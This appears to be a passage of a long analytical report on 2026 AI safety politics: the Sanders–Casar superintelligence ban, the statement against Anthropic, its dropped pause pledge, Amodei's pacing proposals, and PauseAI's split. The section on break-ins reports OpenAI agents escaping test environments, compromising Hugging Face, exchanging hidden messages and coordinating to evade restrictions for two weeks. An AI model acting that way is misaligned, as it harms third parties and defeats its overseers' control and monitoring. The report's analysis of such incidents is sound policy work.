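The grievances do share an objection to who decides. Irreplaceable complains that a few executives decide for everyone, whether the subject is a reservoir, a job or the survival of the species. The pause letter had made this objection in 2023, and a wide coalition makes it stronger, because each group can point to another decision on which nobody consulted it. But adding grievances does not strengthen the charge of recklessness, because a placard about water has no bearing on what executives knew about losing control of AI.

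Profit's role in the argument is unclear. If executives carry on for money, they are acting for their own reasons, and the race defence is much weaker. Yet Coxon, one of the campaign's main witnesses, said Anthropic was motivated instead by a belief that it had to win because others would be less careful. He may have been too generous, but the campaign can't rely on his testimony about the danger and ignore what he said about motive without explaining why.

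Lobbying is better evidence of bad faith, because a company that cannot safely stop alone can at least refrain from opposing rules that would also bind its rivals. In August, Public Citizen accused AI companies of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning of cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded to such criticism by citing safeguards it was developing before any government required them, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

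### Break-ins that had already happened

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sanders's office said Meta had also acknowledged such incidents.

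*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an episode at OpenAI that became public in July. More than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of hidden messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The press release quotes some of the messages, such as "We should obey collective". A model trained on human writing can produce chilling, conspiratorial sentences like these for many reasons. The bigger problem for OpenAI is that its agents broke its rules on a large scale and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

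After these incidents, the campaigners' case no longer rested entirely on predictions about superintelligence. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and the companies admitted what had happened. A two-week delay in detecting a breach is evidence of poor monitoring, regardless of how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

The break-ins support two steps of the campaigners' argument, that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes outside the laboratory and that developers cannot always contain them. They do not show that a more capable system would try to kill people, as the campaigners most feared, or that it would succeed. Chughtai was suitably careful in writing that a misaligned superintelligence "may", like the agents in the Hugging Face incident, escape control and take dangerous actions. Coxon drew some hope from the same attack, calling it a warning shot that had made agreements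 between American developers more likely.

Oddly, Irreplaceable left the break-ins off its list of harms that AI companies were already causing. Stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance are real grievances, but only the break-ins are also an early case of the loss of control the insiders were warning about.

Sanders's office used the companies' own safety pledges to accuse them of breaking their word. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the press release, none of them had "taken meaningful steps" to honor these commitments. That claim is too sweeping, because OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations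 while they added monitoring. Whether these pauses were enough is debatable, but the promises were conditional, and as with the Seoul commitments, the companies largely decide for themselves when the conditions have been met.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before most of the insiders' warnings. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

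The two men unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Its pause on advanced AI development would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these sentences with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

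Such a law would make it much simpler to assign blame, because building the forbidden system would itself be the offence. Prosecutors would no longer have to argue about whether a risk was substantial and unjustified. The difficulty would be in deciding which systems met the definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

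The first part of that definition sets a far lower bar than usual, because a system would only have to match people rather than far outperform them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, a product already on the market could fall under a permanent ban, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

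The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Existing models can deceive people, so a court, which would have to work from the wording, could find that the ban covers them. Casar presumably did not intend to outlaw today's chatbots, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

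Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both statements appear in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). These endorsements are clearer evidence of support for a halt than most of the quotations on Irreplaceable's page, because the employees were backing a specific bill.

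The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one. Sanders compared the task to Reagan's negotiations with Gorbachev.

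The day before Sanders and Casar presented the bill, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill did not yet have a number when it was presented, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had failed to agree on much milder rules. By early December 2026 it had not become law.

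## The 2026 statement against Anthropic and the company's defence

The organisers of the Freeze AI walkout accused AI companies in general. Four weeks later, on 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against Anthropic alone, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. The sale raised a record of more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

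*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI (AI used to build better AI) could concentrate power and escape human control, then racing "to build it first". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power".

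Unlike the earlier campaigns, the coalition did not demand a halt. It also did not explain what rejecting Anthropic's attempt would involve. An investor could comply by not buying the shares, and a legislator by ignoring the company's advice.

This meant that people who would never have signed a call for a pause could sign the statement. The signatories include leaders of several earlier campaigns, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI, Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI and Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who, as "Beff Jezos", founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, as well as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed.

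Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good". An accelerationist can fear that kind of dominance without believing that AI might escape control. Similarly, people who want strict rules can take the phrase "self-serving regulation" to mean that Anthropic's proposals are too weak, while people who want no rules can take it to mean that Anthropic should not be proposing any. The signatures therefore show that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree on what it is doing wrong.

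### Why the company that warns most

The coalition acknowledges in its preamble that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. It singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. Its complaint is that the company's conduct does not match its reputation. The statement does not compare Anthropic's safety record with OpenAI's, and one signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer. Anyone who sees only the words "not a safe AI company" could easily take them for a ranking.

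According to Constantin, the center also complained that Anthropic warned the public about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The two messages do not contradict each other, because a technology can be both dangerous and profitable, but shareholders who have paid for an advantage will expect the company to use it. Critics quoted by NPR similarly said the share sale would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success (McQue, 2026, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

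Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that its reputation is useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published twelve days after the statement, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's commercial success puts pressure on its rivals to be careful too. On his account, Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through its "safety branding".

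That defence works only if real practices support Anthropic's reputation and the company stays near the front. Amodei admits "a real tension" here, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the company's influence on its rivals' standards would not justify speeding up the field.

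The statement is also vague about what Anthropic is racing to build. Amodei distinguishes between using AI for parts of the research, which Anthropic has done for years, and letting models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He calls the second "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Anthropic can therefore do the first and warn against the second without hypocrisy. But the first can gradually become the second, and Amodei says that the world still needs "a principled way to draw a line" between them. Anthropic is moving towards something its chief executive thinks no company should do, and there is no agreed point at which to stop.

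### The pledge to pause

The coalition's best evidence is a promise that Anthropic dropped. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the precautions each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

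A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also gives Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

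This defence appeals to competition, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, so it offers little protection if the company drops it once competition intensifies.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, Anthropic did not break the policy's terms. But he conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". This concession helps the coalition, because a company that uses its safety policy to recruit people should correct them if they think the policy is stronger than it is.

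In its 2024 Seoul commitment, Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep within limits. That promise has no exception for competition, and rewriting the company's own policy did not cancel it.

The coalition is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but wrong that it did so "quietly". The company announced the new policy, an executive explained it to the press and Karnofsky wrote a detailed defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the old policy, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected instead that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots, and said that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends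 core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

The policy's history offers some support for Amodei's Race to the Top. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is better evidence than Amodei's stories about recruits, which outsiders cannot check. But if companies copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also follow when it weakens them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

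### The employees who accused nobody

On 4 June 2026, within months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the same time, it disclosed that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

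Employees across the industry took up the idea on 28 July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said industry, government and society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but the tools for slowing frontier AI development across the industry did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

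The signatories did not ask any company to slow down in the meantime. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but did want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it does not name OpenAI or any other developer. It attributes the problem to "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country.

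The letter accused nobody, and Amodei signed it, along with Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Campaigners could not have got those signatures for a letter that called the companies reckless. But the executives could have done more than petition a government. The letter contains no offer to slow their own companies if the others did the same, which Stop the AI Race was demanding that month.

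A few signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That wording supports blame more readily than the letter's references to pressure, because a company that is unwilling to stop may still be able to.

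### Slowing down without stopping

In September, Amodei made his own case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own incident.

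He nevertheless rejects a general pause. In the November essay he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks that the right choices could make the risks "very small". If he is right, the campaigners are wrong to treat the risk of building frontier AI as fixed, and the risk could increase if careful developers withdrew.

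Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is much weaker than the one Anthropic dropped from its 2023 policy, which required the company to pause if its precautions fell behind its models. A company could be far behind on precautions and still believe that safe AI was eventually possible. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would not trigger the new promise.

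Amodei also explains why he supports slowing down now but thought it "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

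This is a good answer to the pause letter's plan for six months of work on safety protocols, but a weaker one to people who signed because they wanted regulators to catch up. Amodei himself writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and legislators could have used that time in 2023 even if the models were primitive.

### The law Amodei wants

Amodei's November essay proposes a five-part law for frontier developers. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, much as regulators' supervisors work inside some banks.

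The fourth part, a speed limit, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The fifth part would limit the pace of the frontier by letting the government block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

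That last proposal closely resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, except that the government would enforce it and it would bind every frontier developer. The company's position is therefore more consistent than the coalition suggests, because Anthropic decided not to accept such a limit alone and then asked for a law that would impose one on everybody.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes much of the plan on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wants to postpone superintelligence to 2040. But Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. An international agreement is therefore probably necessary, and Amodei says little about one in the November essay. The forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible and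 use the time to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic made some changes without waiting for a law. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

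Anthropic also adopted a short version of the proposed speed limit "as an experiment". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The commitment does not restrict using the model for safety research.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's group used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic has postponed only one training run, and its staff can keep improving their methods with the help of existing models in the meantime.

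A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The table gives estimates of how long it would delay three milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The first two columns of estimates are from Lifland, and the last is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
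|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high. Gould and Bostock point out that the estimates still fall well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. They explain that a company can continue its research with its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

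The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In the autumn he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revised the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days, and he thinks the driver needs to stop.

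Six weeks of extra work on alignment by more than 100 people could make Anthropic's next model safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. Forecasts of when capabilities arrive do not measure that benefit, or any harm to Anthropic from the delay. Losing six weeks could hurt a company with a lead of a few months while making almost no difference to the rest of the world, as one would expect if a single company cannot slow the race by much. Anthropic has nevertheless shown that it can slow down a little, although in February its chief executive and Google DeepMind's had suggested, according to Semafor, that no company could slow down at all without regulation.

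### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's request for regulation also exposes it to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules or regulators to its own interests at the public's expense. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that the company's support for regulation "gets us accused of" this, and the coalition makes much the same charge with the phrase "self-serving regulation".

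Some evidence supports this. In the autumn someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The Center for AI Safety also says that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement to slow down together while keeping their market positions would benefit the leading companies whether or not it improved safety. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

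The November proposals fit the accusation less well. Amodei writes that compliance should not reduce a company's liability, whereas a company trying to use regulation as a shield would want obeying the rules to protect it from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stronger safety laws. The government would gain the power to block Anthropic's own training runs, and a compulsory wait would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. Testing and evaluators would burden a small company more than one worth over a trillion dollars, but few small companies can afford to train a frontier model.

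The November essay's position on state law is hard to reconcile with the leaked bill. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been an opening position in negotiations with Congress. The essay doesn't bind Anthropic's lobbyists, so the bills they support will be better evidence of what the company wants. If they back one that overrides stronger state safety laws, the coalition will have good grounds for calling the company self-serving.

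## The dispute over condemning people who work at AI companies

The coalition that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in November 2026 condemned the company but left its employees to draw their own conclusions. Campaigners who want AI development to stop disagree about whether to condemn employees too. Some blame the race between companies, others blame the work itself, and a few want to shame the people who do it. This dispute had helped cause a rift between PauseAI and PauseAI US before the statement appeared.

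### The race, the work and the worker

PauseAI has usually blamed the race between AI companies. Its *FAQ* describes companies as "locked in a race to the bottom", sacrificing safety for competitive advantage, and calls this "simply the result of market dynamics". On this view, an engineer at OpenAI is like a fisherman in overfished waters. Every crew would be better off if they all stopped, but a crew that stops alone only leaves more fish for the others. It therefore makes more sense to ask the government for a limit than to condemn the crews.

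PauseAI expects its members to speak accordingly. In its statement of values, it asks them to be friendly, open to criticism and "extra careful to not look crazy", although it also promises not to sugarcoat its message. In a playbook, it advises spokespeople to support their claims about the speed of AI progress with statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This makes people inside the companies useful to the group as sources as well as possible recruits.

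After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It goes further in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, rejecting personal attacks as unethical whether or not they work and adding that many people in the industry "believe they are trapped in an AI race they cannot stop". PauseAI knows this partly from its own staff, many of whom spent years in the industry. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was a machine learning engineer, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Their example shows that people in the industry can change their minds, but it is not evidence that politeness persuaded them.

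The FAQ also contains a good reason to doubt that the market explains everything. PauseAI argues that human-level AI is not inevitable because building it requires "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks". Competition explains why companies offer such salaries, but each engineer still decides whether to accept one. People who can earn that much can usually find other work, unlike a fisherman, who may have no other trade.

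Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants campaigners to blame engineers at AI companies personally. In 2025 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, urged people who fear AI to have the courage to say so with conviction. Miller agreed, but thought they also needed the courage to "label other people evil when they're doing evil things". He applied this to people who lead, fund and defend the industry, and even to safety researchers at AI companies, whom he accused of "performative safety-washing".

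Miller argued that people judge other people morally, but seldom abstractions such as competition. In his view, a parent who says that someone is endangering her children but will not denounce him sounds insincere. He also thought that human groups had always enforced their rules by shaming and shunning wrongdoers. He proposed that after AI developers had endured months of shame and ostracism, campaigners should let them earn a way back by "blowing the whistle on their former employers" and joining the fight against superintelligence.

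Soares thought it fair to ask whether someone who considers work at AI companies evil, but keeps quiet out of social discomfort, lacks courage. But he did not want a debate about whether the people who work there are evil, because he expected it to crowd out every other subject.

Others in the discussion condemned the work but refused to condemn the worker's character. One thought it right to tell an employee "The work you're doing is evil" but wrong to call him evil. He cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans who torment him. His wife, Berurya, replies that the psalm is about sins ceasing, not sinners. The writer argued that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. He made an exception for anyone who, after reflection, wants humanity to be replaced.

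People who hold this position can judge conduct as harshly as Miller does. Another participant believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and were morally responsible for it. He still would not call them evil, because he suspected that many would behave decently in other circumstances, and because someone who wrongly helps make an outcast of another person cannot put it right by saying "oops".

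### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). She spent a decade in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and gave up her job in it to campaign for a pause. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, written around the end of 2025, she told her former allies that working at an AI lab was "evil" and "literally being the problem". She complained that they treated "justified, straightforward disapproval" of their complicity as bad manners.

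Her criticism therefore extended beyond the people who build AI. In a later post on X she wrote, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She also thought it was wrong to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. She denied that there was any right way to deliver such criticism, arguing that the people who heard it objected because they were doing wrong.

PauseAI first tried to distance itself from PauseAI US with a disclaimer. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, in which da Rui and Fournes set out PauseAI's plans, described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". One reader replied that only a new name would stop the public from judging each group by the other's behaviour. Another, whom Elmore had criticised personally, said he had asked both organisations several times to object to her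 attacks and that both had refused. He also quoted her as saying that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince", which made it hard for PauseAI US to dismiss them as her private opinions.

By early September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive had emailed supporters to announce that the group "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", though it said it still hoped to work with volunteers in the United States. PauseAI explained its decision by citing the principle "We do not make humans the problem. The problem is their actions." It argued that attacks on character conflicted with its commitment to non-violence and would not win over the people it wanted to bring into talks.

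This position differs from the one in the FAQ. If the problem is people's actions, then market dynamics alone did not cause it, and employees bear some responsibility. PauseAI had moved towards condemning the work but not the people who do it.

According to a critic's summary of one of her posts, Elmore defends confrontation by arguing that the danger is an emergency, that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page that most of its impact will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public takes seriously. A group with that aim can succeed even if it offends AI researchers, as long as it impresses onlookers, but offending them would work against PauseAI's hope of converting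 them.

Elmore had once cut ties with troublesome allies herself. In the comments on *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, someone blamed PauseAI for protesters who had interrupted a talk and called a leading effective altruist a murderer, then learned that the protesters were from Stop AI. Elmore replied that she had thrown out Stop AI's founders because they wanted to do "illegal things and disruptive stunts", and that they had then more or less stolen her group's name. PauseAI had a similar complaint about Elmore, since it too was being harmed by the behaviour of a group people confused with it. One supporter said he had hesitated to join the British branch because he assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach.

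The dispute went beyond the condemnation of lab staff. PauseAI's principle covers them, but the people who complained most bitterly about Elmore were allies or potential allies. The man who had appealed to both organisations works in AI safety outside the companies. He said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery after he posted something friendly about AI companies that he meant as a joke. Another reader, like Elmore, did not take it as a joke. One participant in the discussion guessed that PauseAI had written a general rule about character because listing one person's offences would have looked petty.

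Funding may also have played a part in the split. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots groups as badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field. One participant in the argument over the split said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety projects, had refused to fund PauseAI, and that anger at PauseAI US was part of why funders had turned hostile. PauseAI did not give this as a reason, and a group could sincerely dislike personal attacks while also wanting to avoid losing funding over another group's attacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky took PauseAI's side without accepting all its arguments. He wrote that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his name to do it.

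The weakest of those arguments is that attacking someone's character is at odds with non-violence. Harassment can be frightening, but calling an executive untrustworthy is not a step towards violence. Campaigners also need to judge character, because much of what they ask for is promises. PauseAI itself held a mock trial over Google's broken promises.

A participant in the same discussion suggested a more workable rule: an organisation should report what people did and leave its members to say whom they distrust. For example, it could report that Anthropic made a commitment in its safety policy and later withdrew it. Members can check a claim like that, but no organisation can speak for all of them about whom to distrust. Elmore gave up that separation when she announced that her tweets represented PauseAI US.

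### What fear of extinction commits people to

Miller's charge of hypocrisy is the most interesting argument for condemnation because it starts from what the campaigners already believe. Miller argues that it is hypocritical for them to stay on good terms with people they really think may kill their children.

One answer is that campaigners can believe AI is dangerous without believing that a particular employee is guilty. To blame her, they also have to think that her work adds to the danger, that she knows or should know this, and that she has no adequate justification. PauseAI's staff can fear extinction as much as Miller does and still doubt one of these things about most of the people they used to work with. It is also not insincere to choose the approach one thinks most likely to succeed, as a hostage's relatives might when they speak politely to the kidnapper.

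The argument that mild words show campaigners do not believe in the danger would apply equally to campaigners who use harsh words but go no further. One participant in the discussion of the split observed that the natural response to hearing that "these people are going to kill you" is at least to protest, and "really has no upper bound". Anyone who thinks sincerity requires ostracism therefore needs to explain why it does not require more. The usual explanation is that violence would be wrong and would not work, but then campaigners may also judge ostracism by whether it is right and whether it works.

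Miller is right that excessive politeness can mislead. Someone who believes a project may kill everyone, but tells a friend who works on it only that they "disagree about timelines", is hiding what she thinks. Honesty requires her to tell him that she believes his work is gravely wrong, but she need not judge his character, about which she may have very little evidence.

### Whether the worker knows

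The podcaster Liron Shapira, who has interviewed Elmore, thinks that some of her judgements about people are well reasoned and that others are based on her own impressions. As he roughly describes the reasoning behind the first kind, someone who helps push AI forward despite a high and imminent risk of extinction is doing something morally bad, and is therefore a bad actor. Someone replying to Shapira argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, because "It does matter whether they know what they're doing is bad," but added that people can deceive themselves about this, and that self-deception is also a fault.

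Stigma attached to an employer's name treats all employees alike, even though people who do the same work can deserve different amounts of blame. For example, three engineers might write the same code. One has never thought seriously about the risk. Another thinks the risk is real and believes her presence makes the company more careful. The third believes his work makes catastrophe more likely and does it for the salary. They contribute equally to the danger, but the third deserves far more blame than the second, and how much the first deserves depends on why he has never thought about it.

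Outsiders also have trouble telling the second engineer from the third, because both will say that they are there to make things safer. The third's salary is a motive to believe this as well as to say it. One participant in the discussion with Miller suggested comparing such people with Thomas Midgley, the chemist who insisted that leaded petrol was safe even when others showed him evidence against it. Midgley may have been sincere, but he is still to blame if he refused to consider the evidence. Campaigners can best expose this kind of ignorance by showing people the evidence and asking them to respond, which is difficult once the campaigners have stopped speaking to them.

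Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the people Miller proposed to shame, joined the discussion. He doubted that shaming would work and compared it to the tactics of the animal rights group PETA. He was most offended by the mention of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Participants had brought up Eichmann while arguing over what makes a person evil, and at least one defended comparing him to careerists in AI laboratories. Barak, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, called the comparison abhorrent. He wrote that he took the risk from AI "very seriously" and that this was "precisely why" he worked on alignment.

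Miller answered that he rated the danger no higher than the heads of the AI companies did, but that they went ahead anyway, which he called evil. This is a fair reply to an executive who orders the training of the next model, but a weaker one to Barak, who says he is trying to reduce the danger. To condemn Barak on the same ground, Miller has to show that alignment work at OpenAI does more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

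Barak's reaction is only one man's, and people under attack have an obvious reason to say that attacks don't work. But he was reading his critics by choice and had ordered Soares's book in advance, and the comparison with Eichmann gave him a reason to stop listening to them.

### A way back, or a trial

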